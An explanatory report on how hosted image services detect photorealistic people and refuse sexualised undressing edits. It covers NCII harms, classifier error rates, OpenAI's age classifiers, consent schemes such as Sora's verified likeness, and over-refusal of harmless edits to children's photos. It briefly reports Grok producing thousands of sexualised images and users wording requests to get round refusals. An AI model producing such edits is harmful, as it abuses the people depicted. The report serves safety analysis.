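# How hosted image services block sexualised edits of uploaded photos of real people

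## How a hosted service edits an uploaded photo, and where it can refuse

A hosted image service makes and changes pictures on its provider's computers. A user sends in a photograph and an instruction, and the service sends back a new picture. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok all work this way. People use these tools to restore old portraits, change backgrounds or see themselves in a different jacket. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the total across the company's products at 4 billion images a week, including pictures made from scratch as well as edits.

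People can also use these tools to undress a stranger in a photo. Providers try to prevent this with checks that run while the service is in use. This is possible because every upload, request and result passes through their machines. The checks look for a photorealistic person in the upload (a human figure that looks photographed, whether or not the person exists) and for a request to sexualise that person. If both are present, the service should refuse, whoever the person is.

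### Non-consensual intimate imagery

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of a person, real or synthetic, that somebody makes or shares without that person's consent. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) map the technologies behind synthetic NCII in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. They also count threats to make or share such an image for money, and they avoid the phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" implies consent. An image need not show full nudity to count, and Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) include attempts to remove women's hijabs in *Position*.

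Most of the people in these images are women and girls. Ding and colleagues list psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm, and describe victims who withdraw from online spaces for fear of harassment. Making the images now takes much less skill. In 2017, abusers usually pasted a celebrity's face onto another body with software that took some expertise to run. Now they need only one yearbook photo and a few minutes. The problem has also spread from dedicated "nudifier" apps to general-purpose assistants. In December 2025, Grok produced thousands of such images on X.

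A sexualised edit harms the person shown even if nobody believes it is real. Qiwei and colleagues separate harm to the viewer, who may be deceived, from harm to the subject, whose likeness is used without consent, and point out that forums trading in these images already label them as fake. A watermark or a "made with AI" notice does very little for the person shown, which is a strong reason to stop the image before anyone receives it.

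### From upload to result

Suppose a user uploads a portrait of a colleague in a winter coat and types an instruction. In a chat product, both go first to a chat model, the language model that holds the conversation. It can answer in words or pass the photo and an instruction to an image tool, which produces a new picture that the service returns to the chat. ChatGPT gained such an image model in March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a system that can take images as inputs and transform them. (A system card is a developer's account of a model's tests and safeguards.) Software developers can also reach OpenAI's image models through a programming interface, and those requests need not involve a chat model.

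An image tool can edit an uploaded photo in two ways. One is inpainting, in which the user or the software marks a region of the photo, called the mask, and the model fills it with new content that matches the surroundings. Everything outside the mask stays the same, so if the mask covers only the person's coat, the face in the result matches the upload pixel for pixel.

The other is instruction-based editing, in which the user describes the change and the model generates the entire picture again, guided by the upload and the instruction. The face in the result is a new rendering, and how closely it resembles the original depends on the quality of the model. Providers have worked hard on this resemblance because customers dislike it when a request for a new background also alters their face. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found that the September 2026 version, ChatGPT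 Images 2.5, was much better than its predecessor at preserving the likeness of people and pets. Users can change clothing, among other things, while keeping more of the subject's appearance, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*.

The interface doesn't reliably show which editing method a service uses. ChatGPT has an Erase brush, and a user can also pin a comment such as "change this to blue" to one spot in a picture. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 is out* reports that the brush stroke need not be accurate as long as it makes clear what should be removed, which suggests that the stroke guides the edit without strictly limiting it to the marked area. PhotoWorkout's *We Ran OpenAI’s New Image Model on Real Photos* likewise concludes that the model regenerates the whole frame. Both are hands-on reviews rather than technical accounts,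 so this is likely but not settled.

With either method, a user can keep the face and replace the body, which makes an undressing edit possible. Qiwei and colleagues call this non-consensual modification, because the likeness is deliberately kept while the rest changes. The photo doesn't show what is under the coat, so the model generates a plausible body and joins it to a recognisable face. A tool that can put the colleague in a summer suit already has most of the ability needed for the abusive edit, so the provider has to distinguish the two requests by some other means.

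### Where the service can refuse

The chat model can refuse before the image tool starts. It can see the conversation so far, including any purpose the user has stated and any earlier attempt, and usually the photo, but not the finished picture. It learns to refuse in training, and a user may find wording that avoids a refusal. OpenAI (2025) treated these refusals as a separate layer in its tests of the March 2025 model, measuring the system once with prompt and output blocking alone and once with chat-model refusals added.

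A request check tests the user's instruction. It takes little compute because it runs before the service generates anything, but it works much better when it has the photo too. "Take off the outer layer" is harmless if the photo shows an onion, but may be a request to undress someone if it shows a person. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks both with and without the image. A language model tests each request against policy before it reaches the image model, and a later step analyses images and prompts together for "potential malicious edits".

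An input check can detect nudity in the uploaded photo, signs that the subject is a child, or the presence of a photorealistic person. On its own, it has no information about the edit the user wants. The portrait in the winter coat would pass any sensible input check because the photo itself is harmless.

The output check runs after the tool has made the picture and before the user receives it. Clever wording matters much less here, because the check can test what the model actually drew. But it may not have the original photo for comparison. A picture of a woman in a bikini could be a repaired holiday snapshot or an edit that removed the colleague's coat, and only a comparison with the upload would tell them apart. OpenAI uses one safety model to monitor both inputs and outputs, but does not state in the card whether that model compares the result with the original. An output check also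 costs more, because the service has already paid to generate any picture it blocks.

Account review happens later, over hours or days, and can use the user's history, which the other checks may not have. An oddly worded request that succeeds looks very different when it follows twenty refusals. Review comes too late for any image the user has already saved, but it can prevent the next one. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI describes this process in detail only for biological misuse, where automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns and the company suspends some accounts. For the sexualisation of children, Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that ChatGPT will remove a flagged conversation and pause the user's access for 24 hours, with longer restrictions or account closure for repeated violations.

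The provider does not find out at any step of this process whether the person in the photo agreed to the edit. A user can claim consent, but the provider has no practical way to verify this from a photo and a line of text.

### Classifiers and their errors

Most of these checks use a classifier, a program that scores an item. A request check might give the winter-coat request 0.03 and an undressing request 0.96, on a scale where 1 means near certainty that the request breaks the rules. The provider chooses a threshold, say 0.8, and the service blocks anything that scores above it.

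A classifier produces a false positive when it flags something the rules permit, and a false negative when it lets through something it should have flagged. The invented counts below are for 10,000 edit requests, 100 of which ask for a sexualised edit of a photorealistic person.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should be refused | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Permitted | 60 | 9,840 | 9,900 |
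| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag:

precision = 90 / (90 + 60) = 60%

Recall is the share of items deserving a flag that the classifier flagged:

recall = 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%

Moving the threshold trades precision against recall. If the provider lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5, the classifier might flag 98 of the 100 bad requests and also 400 of the permitted ones. Recall rises to 98%, but precision drops to about 20%, because only 98 of the 498 flags are right. The choice of threshold depends on how much worse the provider thinks it is to produce one abusive image than to turn away several people with ordinary requests.

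Precision also depends on how common bad requests are. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests are bad, the same classifier at the same 0.8 threshold flags 9 of them and about 61 permitted ones, so precision falls from 60% to about 13%. A provider that tests its system on a set full of hostile requests will therefore get a precision figure that does not apply to daily traffic.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for a related problem, detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM). El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that human reviewers confirmed 72% of the images flagged in live use as previously unknown abuse material, which is a measure of the tool's precision. OpenAI also estimates that the tool flags 48% fewer images than the existing system while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, so each flag is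 about twice as likely to be right. These are the company's own measurements, and they concern a different kind of image from an undressed adult. Recall is harder to measure in any such system because someone has to check a sample of the unflagged images and count the misses.

The usual way to build a classifier is to have people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe and train a program on them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the program never receives the written policy, so changing the policy means retraining. A safety reasoning model instead takes both the policy and the item as inputs and works out whether the policy forbids the item, so the provider can rewrite the policy without retraining. This approach is slower and needs more computing power, and OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.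 For biology and self-harm, the company combines the two. A small, fast classifier with high recall flags content that might be relevant, and the reasoning model then reviews only what was flagged, so low precision in the classifier does less damage.

### Deployment-time checks and training-time measures

All the checks on this path run at deployment, while people are using the service. A provider can also act earlier, by removing material from the model's training data or by retraining the model to behave differently.

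A model's training data affects what images it can make. Ding and colleagues recount that the 2019 undressing app DeepNude could not produce images of men because its developers had trained it only on images of women. Researchers have also found pornography, and in some cases known CSAM, in large general-purpose image collections, so a model can learn to make abusive images without anyone planning it. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation &amp; abuse* (2025) describes the company's removal of CSAM from its training data as an initial step, followed by monitoring, blocking and bans once the service is running.

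However, filtering training data has limits. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could generate CSAM even after their developers had filtered the data. One plausible reason is that a model can combine things it learned separately. In photo editing, the user also supplies the victim's likeness in the uploaded photo, so filtering the training data cannot remove it.

The chat model's refusals fall between the two kinds of measure because they happen during use but come from training. The practical difference between the two kinds is that a provider can change a threshold or a written policy faster than it can retrain a model, and can apply the change to every user at once.

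That control exists only while the provider runs the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the provider's checks. Changes to the training data still have some effect, but a user can undo part of that effect by training the model further on other images. Ding and colleagues describe tens of thousands of variants of open-weight models, such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, that people have adapted to produce NCII, mostly of women.

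## Why the rule protects any person in a photo and not only famous ones

A provider that runs its own model still has to decide whom its checks protect. When image generators took only text, a user who wanted a picture of an actress usually had to type her name, and the provider could check it against a list. Such a list is much less useful for photo editing, because the user can upload a picture of her instead of typing her name.

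This is where the argument for an identity-independent rule starts. Such a rule protects any photorealistic person without asking who it is. The argument goes like this:

1. A name filter works only if the request contains a name.
2. An uploaded photo usually comes without one.
3. Most targets are private people, who would not be on a list of names anyway.
4. The service cannot verify that the person shown has consented.
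5. So the service should refuse a sexualised edit whenever the upload shows a photorealistic person.

The steps about names are fairly well supported, but the claim about private people rests largely on one study of one forum. A service can't verify consent from an uploaded photo alone, but it can if it builds a separate process, as OpenAI did for its video app Sora.

### Names and faces

A name filter protects people a model can draw from their names. For its older DALL·E models, OpenAI used technical measures intended to stop them from producing any image of a public figure. Private people hardly needed this protection, because a model that has never seen labelled photos of someone can't draw her from her name.

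Editing is not limited to famous people, because an uploaded photo, such as the portrait of the colleague in the winter coat, already shows what the person looks like. A name might appear in the conversation or on a work badge in the picture, but the edit works just as well without it.

A service could try to identify the person from their face, which is possible for famous people but not very accurate. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) sorted thousands of images by whether they showed celebrities or private people. A classifier trained on a fixed set of identities got 68% right. Google's Gemini did better but tended to mistake ordinary people for celebrities, so the researchers added a second Gemini agent to check the first one's answers. The two agents together reached 88% accuracy on 100 hand-labelled images. A service that used this method to decide whom to protect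 would misclassify about one person in eight.

Even if the service correctly identified a user's colleague in a photo, her name would not show whether she had agreed to the edit.

### How many targets are private people

Cui and colleagues studied 4chan's Adult Requests board, an anonymous forum where one user posts a photo and asks for a sexual image of the person, and another user makes it. They collected 41 days of archived threads, from 27 January to 8 March 2026, containing 80,366 posts with 49,874 media files.

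Software then discarded images without sexual content, checked the rest for signs of AI generation, and ran a second detector to find real photos in which only the clothing had changed. The researchers trained that second detector on just 206 images. They included all 8,203 videos they could process, after a manual check of 200 showed that more than 98% were AI-generated sexual content. The final sample had 24,105 items.

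The broad definition of a celebrity included influencers with more than 10,000 followers on a single platform. Everyone else counted as private.

| | Celebrities | Private people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 46.53% | 53.47% |
| Videos | 39.74% | 60.26% |
| All items | 44.22% | 55.78% |
| Requests | 25.25% | 74.75% |

The figure for items is less precise than its decimal places imply. The celebrity classifier is wrong about 12% of the time, and if every error had labelled a celebrity as a private person, private people's true share of items would be about 44%. In the same worst case, their share of requests would still be about 63%. However, these percentages count files, and a celebrity can appear in dozens of files while a private person usually appears in only a few. Private people's share would therefore be larger if distinct people were counted instead.

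Cui and colleagues contrast their figure of 55.8% for ordinary people with 4.7% in earlier studies and conclude that abuse has shifted away from famous people. Part of that difference probably comes from where researchers looked. Earlier work covered MrDeepFakes, a marketplace that restricted targets to celebrities, and public collections of models. On 4chan, 61 named accounts posted about a fifth of all items. Some of these producers set rules about whom they would depict, and at least one refused celebrities, so the preferences of a few people may have affected the overall figure.

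Still, newer tools can work from a single photo, which is a technical reason to expect a real shift towards people who are not famous. An older method was to train an add-on for an image model on about 20 clear photos of one person, and these are much easier to find for a celebrity than for a neighbour. Of the sexual add-ons for particular people that users shared on the board, 98.6% depicted female celebrities. In a separate set of requests to test editors on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, only 3.6% involved recognisable people, as a later section describes.

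The case for protecting private people would hold even if they were a minority of the targets. The board received 12,615 requests for images of private people in those 41 days, and a list of famous names would have protected none of them. Nor would it have protected celebrities very well. The researchers found 2,700 celebrities, and the 50 most targeted accounted for 38% of the celebrity items, or about 17% of all items. A filter that recognised those 50 people perfectly would have missed the other 83%.

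Most of this material seems to have come from open-weight models. A commercial detector attributed about 42% of the wholly AI-generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15% to Flux. For videos, it attributed 66.5% to the Wan model. The researchers left undressing edits out of this count because the detector could not reliably identify the model behind a partly real photo. They also found links to Grok and Meta AI, and a few cases of users getting around the restrictions of general-purpose services. The study is therefore good evidence of whom abusers want to target, but not of how much abuse a hosted service's checks prevent.

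### OpenAI's change of March 2025

When OpenAI launched a new image model in ChatGPT in March 2025, it stopped trying to block every picture of public figures and instead gave adult public figures the same safeguards it had built for edits of uploaded photos of people. The service could now draw a politician at her desk, but it would try to block an erotic picture of her, just as it would try to block an erotic edit of an uploaded photo of somebody's neighbour. OpenAI still forbade photorealistic images of public figures under 18, and adult public figures could ask not to be depicted at all.

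Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the decision in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wanted the policy to apply equally to everyone whatever their "status", and did not want the company to judge who was "important enough". OpenAI's own document adds the practical reason that the change made educational, historical, satirical and political images possible.

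The change loosened protection for public figures overall, because it removed a block that had covered every kind of picture of them. But it put famous and private people under the same rule for sexual images, so OpenAI no longer had to decide whether a local councillor or an influencer with 9,000 followers was famous enough to protect.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 treats sexual deepfakes of real people as a breach of policy, but it mentions no check that identifies the person. A check on pixels can at best detect whether someone looks photographed, so in practice the service has to treat a photorealistic person as a real one.

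### Why a photo cannot show consent

Consent is an agreement to a particular use. A portrait may show that someone was willing to be photographed, but not what she would allow other people to do with the picture later. Even a nude photo that she took herself and sent to a partner does not show that she agreed to let him alter it. The same file could come from her or from a former partner, so even with better image analysis, the provider would need information from outside the image to determine whether she consented.

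The service could ask the user whether everyone in the photo has consented. In March 2026, Sora let people turn photos of family and friends into videos if they first attested that they had the consent of everyone shown, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). An abuser could lie about this. OpenAI does not seem to have relied on the attestation much, because it set stricter limits on these videos than on videos of people who had verified their own likeness. The attestation may still be useful afterwards, since closing a user's account is easier to justify if they lied about having consent.

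A service could also offer an opt-out register, as OpenAI did for public figures in 2025. This can work when a user asks the model to draw someone by name. One reader of Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures, but extending the register to them would be difficult. To stop edits of uploaded photos, the register would have to contain each person's face, and the service would have to compare every upload with it. A private person would also need to know that the register existed and sign up with each provider before anyone misused her photo.

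Registration has not always protected famous people either. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* reports that the actor's likeness appeared on Sora 2 although he had opted out. Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted videos of figures such as Michael Jackson and Martin Luther King Jr. only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union. A private person usually has no estate or union to complain on her behalf.

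A provider could protect people who never registered by matching faces against a much larger database, but it would need reference photos of nearly everyone. It would also have to scan every face in every upload, including passers-by in the background and people whose photos the user only wanted to brighten. A leak would be serious because people can't change their faces the way they change a password. European data protection law puts special restrictions on biometric data that identifies a person. Matching also fails when a face is unclear. Cui and colleagues used face matching to pair requests on 4chan with the resulting images, and they expect that it missed some pairs for this reason. Even a correct match would only identify the person, and the provider would still lack their consent.

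### Verified likeness in Sora

OpenAI came closest to verifying consent with Sora 2, a video model released with a social app in September 2025. People could add themselves to videos through a feature that OpenAI first called "cameo" and later "characters". To prevent impersonation, OpenAI required them to authenticate themselves by following a series of instructions (Axios, *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos*, 2025).

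The owner of a character decided who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. She could see and delete any video that included her, even other users' unpublished drafts. A stricter setting limited major changes to her appearance and kept her out of embarrassing situations. OpenAI also took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not enrolled.

Verification of this kind doesn't protect people who never enrolled if users can upload photos of them. OpenAI therefore restricted uploads of images showing any photorealistic person when it launched the model, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. This restriction applied regardless of identity, so it covered everyone outside the consent scheme. OpenAI later relaxed it when it let users attest to other people's consent.

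The scheme is no longer running, because OpenAI announced the closure of Sora in March 2026 and the product has been unavailable since 26 April. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) links the closure to a wider retreat from "side quests", so the closure is weak evidence about whether the verification worked. The article, from October, also relays a report that OpenAI was discussing access to the model with a film-tools startup, but it mentions no plan to bring back the likeness scheme.

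OpenAI tried to block all sexual material on Sora, even for people who had verified their own likeness, so Sora was not a test of consent to sexual images either. The scheme does show that a provider can get permission directly from the person depicted, so the original argument's claim about consent is too strong. A service can't verify consent from an upload, but it can ask people to verify themselves in advance. The argument for refusing photos still applies to everyone who hasn't done so.

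### What the rule costs people who do no harm

How much the rule restricts users depends on what else a provider permits. OpenAI's policy in March 2025 was to prevent erotic imagery in general, so most people who wanted a nude edit there would have been refused anyway. Protecting any person in a photo makes more difference at services that allow adult content. Ding and colleagues note that AI companies have begun adding "spicy" and "erotica" modes to their chatbots.

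The strongest objection to the rule probably comes from an adult who wants a sexual image of herself. She is editing her own photo, and the service refuses because of what other users might do with the photos they upload. Defenders of the rule can reply that wrongly refusing her does much less harm than wrongly allowing an abusive edit. She loses a convenient tool, but she can still take a photo or run an open-weight model. Once someone has saved an abusive image, the victim may never be able to get rid of it.

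This reply is convincing as long as the service cannot check who is asking. It would be weaker if the service compared the uploaded photo with a live view of the user's face, which would need only two pictures and no database of strangers. But that check would still process biometric data, and an abusive partner could force someone to take part. A matching error would also produce the kind of image the rule is meant to prevent.

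Consenting performers lose more, because this is their work and they might reasonably want to earn money by licensing their likenesses. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's site, points to Jake Paul, who presented himself as Sora's first celebrity cameo user, as a hint of such an arrangement. A provider could make a separate agreement with a studio that holds signed contracts, but it could not safely extend the exception to its public upload page, where anyone might submit a photo of the same performer.

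Porn performers also need the rule's protection. Their bodies were often the ones used in early celebrity face-swaps, as Ding and colleagues note. A rule that exempted people who already appear in sexual images would leave performers open to any edit, including edits showing acts they would never have agreed to film. American law would not reliably fill that gap. According to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, most but not all states have some right of publicity, which protects people against misappropriation of their likeness.

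Artists also object that the nude is an old subject and that a photographer may hold a signed release from the model. Jang's general argument supports them. She thinks companies give too much weight to hypothetical worst cases and too little to everyday benefits, and that their employees should not decide what people may create. But she was explaining looser rules on other subjects, and she set the limit at real-world harm, which an undressing edit of a real person plainly causes.

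A painter can often avoid the problem, because a rule about photorealistic people doesn't cover drawings and paintings, though the provider may still restrict those under other rules. A photographer can't, since the photographic look triggers the refusal. She could send the provider her release, but someone would have to check that the document is genuine, that it belongs to this photo and that it covers this edit. That might be practical for a few professional customers, but hardly for a free consumer service with millions of users. Photographers therefore have to use ordinary editing software on their own computers.

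The rule also covers photorealistic people who do not exist, although there may be no victim when a designer changes the clothes of an invented character. Defenders of the rule say that the service can't reliably tell an invented person from a real one, and that an abuser could claim the person in his photo is invented. The 4chan study gives this some support. Its commercial detector classed 2,363 images as real, and the researchers needed their second detector to find that AI had altered the clothing.

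A narrower exception might work for characters that the service itself created. OpenAI watermarks its images to help it recognise its own output, but it applies its provenance marks to edits as well as to pictures made from scratch, so a mark alone would not show that the person was invented. The provider would have to record how each picture began and confirm that no uploaded photo of a person went into it. Even then, an invented face could resemble a real person by chance, or a user could have described a real person closely enough to get a likeness.

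## How a classifier decides that a photo shows a real person

From pixels alone, a classifier can detect only whether a picture looks like a photograph of a person. Providers use that result as a substitute for knowing whether the person is real.

OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) forbids users to edit images of "any real individual" without that person's explicit consent. But the classifier that OpenAI had described four months earlier sorts uploads by whether a person in them looks photographed. The two criteria usually give the same result, but they differ for a painted portrait of a living politician and for a photorealistic generated face that belongs to nobody.

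### Four questions about one image

"Is that a real person?" can mean several things, and an image can answer only some of them.

| Question | Can the image alone answer it? |
| --- | --- |
| Is there a human in the picture? | Usually, though small or partly hidden figures are hard |
| Does the human look photographed? | Yes, apart from borderline cases, because the question is about appearance |
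| Does the human exist? | No |
| Is the human a child? | Only roughly, because the image shows apparent age and not a date of birth |

Software that detects AI-generated images doesn't determine whether the person in the image exists, because an AI-generated image can show a real person, as an undressing edit does.

Any classifier that judges a real person's age from appearance will sometimes mistake a 22-year-old for a 16-year-old, or the reverse, as people do. The provider can choose which of these mistakes the classifier makes more often. An invented person has no true age, so the classifier can judge only how old they look.

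### Cases that test the definition

An AI-generated portrait is an easy case. If it looks like a photo, it counts, even if the person was invented.

Game renders are harder to classify because some look more photographic than others. A blocky character from an old game clearly doesn't look photographic, but a recent one with convincing skin and lighting may. Some studios also build characters from scans of actors, and a rule based on photographic appearance would miss a real actor's likeness in a figure that plainly comes from a game.

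A genuine photo of a mannequin or statue contains no human, so the right answer is "no photorealistic person", although a good wax figure could fool a human viewer too. Mistaking a figure for a person does little harm under a rule against sexualised edits. A shop owner could still put a different jacket on a mannequin, and the service would refuse only if she asked for an edit that would be sexual if done to a person.

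In a genuine photo of a museum painting, the classifier should count a visitor standing beside the frame as a real person, but not the woman on the canvas, who looks painted. If it gives the whole upload one label, the label doesn't show which of the two triggered it. Because the test is appearance, the woman also counts if the painting is realistic enough to pass for a photo.

Figures in the background count, however small they are. They are easy to miss, partly because many image classifiers shrink a picture before analysing it, which can leave a distant swimmer only a few pixels tall.

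A photo of a torso without a face also counts as showing a real person. Face matching wouldn't work, but the user may know who it is, and other people may recognise a tattoo or a bedroom. A rule that doesn't depend on identity can protect this person if the classifier can recognise a body without a face, although age is harder to judge when the face is missing.

OpenAI has not published separate results for any of these cases, so how well its classifier handles them is unknown.

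### OpenAI's three labels

OpenAI introduced its photorealistic-person classifier with the ChatGPT image model of March 2025. The company built it from an under-18 classifier that it already used for Sora, and ran it on every uploaded image to predict whether any of them showed a minor. It gives one of three labels:

1. No photorealistic person
2. Photorealistic adult
3. Photorealistic child

The first label covers both an empty beach and a cartoon family, so the classifier doesn't distinguish images with no human from images with a human who looks drawn. None of the labels indicates whether the person exists.

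OpenAI has not explained how the classifier works inside, but a classifier with several labels typically gives an image a score for each one. Suppose the portrait of the colleague in the winter coat scores 0.02 for no photorealistic person, 0.68 for adult and 0.30 for child. If the highest score wins, the label is "adult". But OpenAI tuned its classifier to resolve borderline cases as "child". One way to do that would be to choose "child" whenever its score exceeds 0.25, and the colleague would then get the wrong label. (These scores are invented.)

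"Child" also wins in mixed groups. A wedding photo with thirty adults and one flower girl should come back as "photorealistic child".

At launch, OpenAI did not allow any edits to uploaded images that the classifier labelled as showing photorealistic children. A parent could not, for example, ask ChatGPT to remove a stain from a child's school photo. Users could still generate a photorealistic child from a text description, within OpenAI's other rules.

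The "adult" label did not block ordinary edits. OpenAI presents the classifier as a child-safety measure. It also mentions safeguards for edits of photorealistic people, including blocks on erotic content. Using the "adult" label to help refuse undressing edits would be an obvious step, but OpenAI does not say whether these safeguards use the classifier.

### What the test results mean

OpenAI tested the classifier on close to 4,000 images, grouped by whether they showed children or adults and whether they were photorealistic. It published the number of images in each photorealistic group, along with precision and recall. The last three columns below are estimates calculated from those figures.

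| Group | Images | Precision | Recall | Correctly labelled | Missed | Wrongly given this label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any photorealistic person | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 | 2,013 | 20 | 211 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 | 713 | 206 | 178 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1,080 | 33 | 270 |

The adult and child groups add up to 2,032, one fewer than the published total, which makes no practical difference.

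For the first row, the calculation is:

correctly labelled = 0.99 × 2,033 ≈ 2,013

all images given either person label = 2,013 / 0.905 ≈ 2,224

wrongly given a person label = 2,224 − 2,013 = 211

For a rule against sexualised edits, the classifier's most serious mistake is to find no photorealistic person in a photo that shows one. Confusing an adult with a child doesn't weaken the rule, because it protects both. The classifier missed about 20 people in the test, or about 1%, but the true count could be anywhere from about 10 to 30 because OpenAI rounded the recall figure. A missed person may still be protected, since the service also checks the request and the finished picture.

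The classifier also wrongly labelled 211 non-photorealistic images as photographs of people, about one in nine of the roughly 1,970 in the set. The categories suggest that all the non-photorealistic images depicted people in some form, such as drawings or cartoons. If so, the test did not measure how often the classifier detects a person in a photo of something else, such as a sofa, which is presumably much rarer.

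The results for adults are much worse. About 206 of the 919 adults did not get the "adult" label. The classifier missed only about 20 people of any age, so even if all of them were adults, it must have labelled at least 186 adults, or about one in five, as children. (With the least favourable rounding, the minimum is about 175.) At launch, ChatGPT refused to make any edit to a photo of someone labelled as a child, even to change the background.

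These counts come from a test set, and OpenAI does not explain how it chose the images. If it deliberately included many young-looking adults, the error rate for ordinary users would be lower. However, the test set also contained more children than adults, which makes the "child" label look more precise than it would be if most photos showed adults. If 1,000 uploaded photos showed 900 adults and 100 children, a classifier with the same error rates would label about 97 of the children and 182 of the adults as "child", and only about a third of those labels would be right.

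The under-18 classifier for Sora had almost the same headline results but made different mistakes. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) gives precision of 81% and recall of 98% on 4,974 images, with the full counts:

| Image shows | Images | Flagged as a real child | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 2.6% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 30.8% |
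| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 0.7% |

(The accuracy figures that OpenAI printed for the two adult groups appear to be swapped, so the shares here come from the counts.)

The older classifier rarely mistook a realistic adult for a child. Drawings and other fictitious pictures of children made up 323 of its 366 false alarms. OpenAI allowed users to upload such pictures if they were not sexual, so the classifier was flagging permitted material. But in the 2025 test, adults made up more than two-thirds of the images wrongly labelled as children. This is probably due in part to the decision to label doubtful cases "child". OpenAI also used different test sets, so the results do not prove that the newer classifier was worse with adults.

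Neither test shows which adults the classifier mistook for children. When OpenAI released Sora, it acknowledged research in which age-prediction models systematically underestimated the age of people from certain racial groups. If the 2025 classifier had the same bias, ChatGPT would have turned away adults from those groups more often. OpenAI published no results by race or sex.

As of December 2026, no provider, including OpenAI, appears to have published newer accuracy figures for this kind of check. OpenAI's cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 give results for the safety system as a whole, not for detecting people or judging their age. The safety reasoning model that monitors uploads in both versions may have replaced the classifier or may run alongside it. The 99% recall figure therefore describes a system from March 2025 that OpenAI may no longer use.

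### Whether photos of children are still off limits

It is unclear whether ChatGPT still refuses every edit of a child's photo. In March 2025, OpenAI described this as a rule for launch and promised to evaluate whether it could safely allow such edits later. Its July 2025 image policy bans sexualising children but has no general ban on editing their photos. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 neither repeat nor withdraw the launch rule.

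The best evidence that the rule stayed in place after the launch covers only one model on one platform, Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which offers OpenAI's models to business customers. Microsoft's *Gpt-image-1* (2025), a catalogue entry last updated in December of that year, lists policies intended to block uploads with photorealistic depictions of minors.

Microsoft describes a looser rule for a newer group of models, including GPT-image-2. According to *Azure OpenAI image generation models*, the service blocks photorealistic images of minors by default, but customers can request access, and enterprise-tier customers get it automatically. The passage appears under a heading about generating images, so it may not apply to edits of uploaded photos.

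When Sora 2's classifiers detected a possible minor in an upload, OpenAI applied tighter safety thresholds to any video made from it instead of refusing automatically. After Sora began to accept photos of family and friends in March 2026, FutureFive New Zealand reported tighter limits for images that included "children or young-looking people". An adult whom the classifier mistakes for a child can therefore still use the service, but with stricter limits.

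Adobe was still refusing children's photos outright in late 2025. When FlexAce (2025), in *What user guidelines have I violated*, asked on Adobe's forum why a tool had rejected an innocent edit, a community manager replied that nobody could use the tool to edit images of children "under any circumstances". Another user, sswitze1 (2025), in *Your AI logic for user guidelines is highly flawed*, complained that Adobe's Firefly would not smooth wrinkled shirts in family portraits, and learned that it would not generate an image if there were children in the photo. These are forum replies rather than formal policy, but they agree.

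The argument for refusing all edits of children's photos is that a sexualised image of a child is among the worst things an image service can produce. Under a blanket refusal, a cleverly worded request can't get such an edit past the request check. The protection depends on the age classifier, though, and about 3% of the children in OpenAI's 2025 test did not get the "child" label. The refusal also affects parents with harmless requests and adults who look young. Using tighter thresholds instead would spare most of them, but the service would then depend on its other checks to recognise every sexualised edit of a child.

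## What counts as a sexualised edit

After a service finds a photorealistic person in an upload, it has to decide whether the edit would sexualise that person. An edit is sexualised if it adds nudity, removes or reduces clothing, or puts the person in a sexual pose, act or context.

Taken literally, the part about clothing would forbid swapping the colleague's winter coat for a summer suit. It needs a limit, for instance that the change must expose or outline parts of the body that people usually cover in that setting. Most of the hard cases come from deciding what people "usually" cover, which differs between swimmers and office workers, and between women who wear a hijab and women who don't.

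### Nudity, requests and changes

A sexual change is a difference between the upload and the result, so it is separate from nudity in either picture and from a sexual request by the user. Any of the three can occur without the others. A photographer who removes dust from a nude photo produces a picture with nudity but no sexual change. A user may ask for something sexual and get the photo back almost unaltered. Another user may ask only for a beach in the background, and the image model may replace his colleague's suit with a bikini to match.

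A rule against sexualised edits is about the change. The table crosses two kinds of upload with two kinds of result.

| | Result shows office clothes | Result shows swimwear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upload shows office clothes | Office photo with its colours corrected: permit | Office photo altered to swimwear: refuse |
| Upload shows swimwear | Swimmer put in a suit: permit | Beach photo with its colours corrected: permit |

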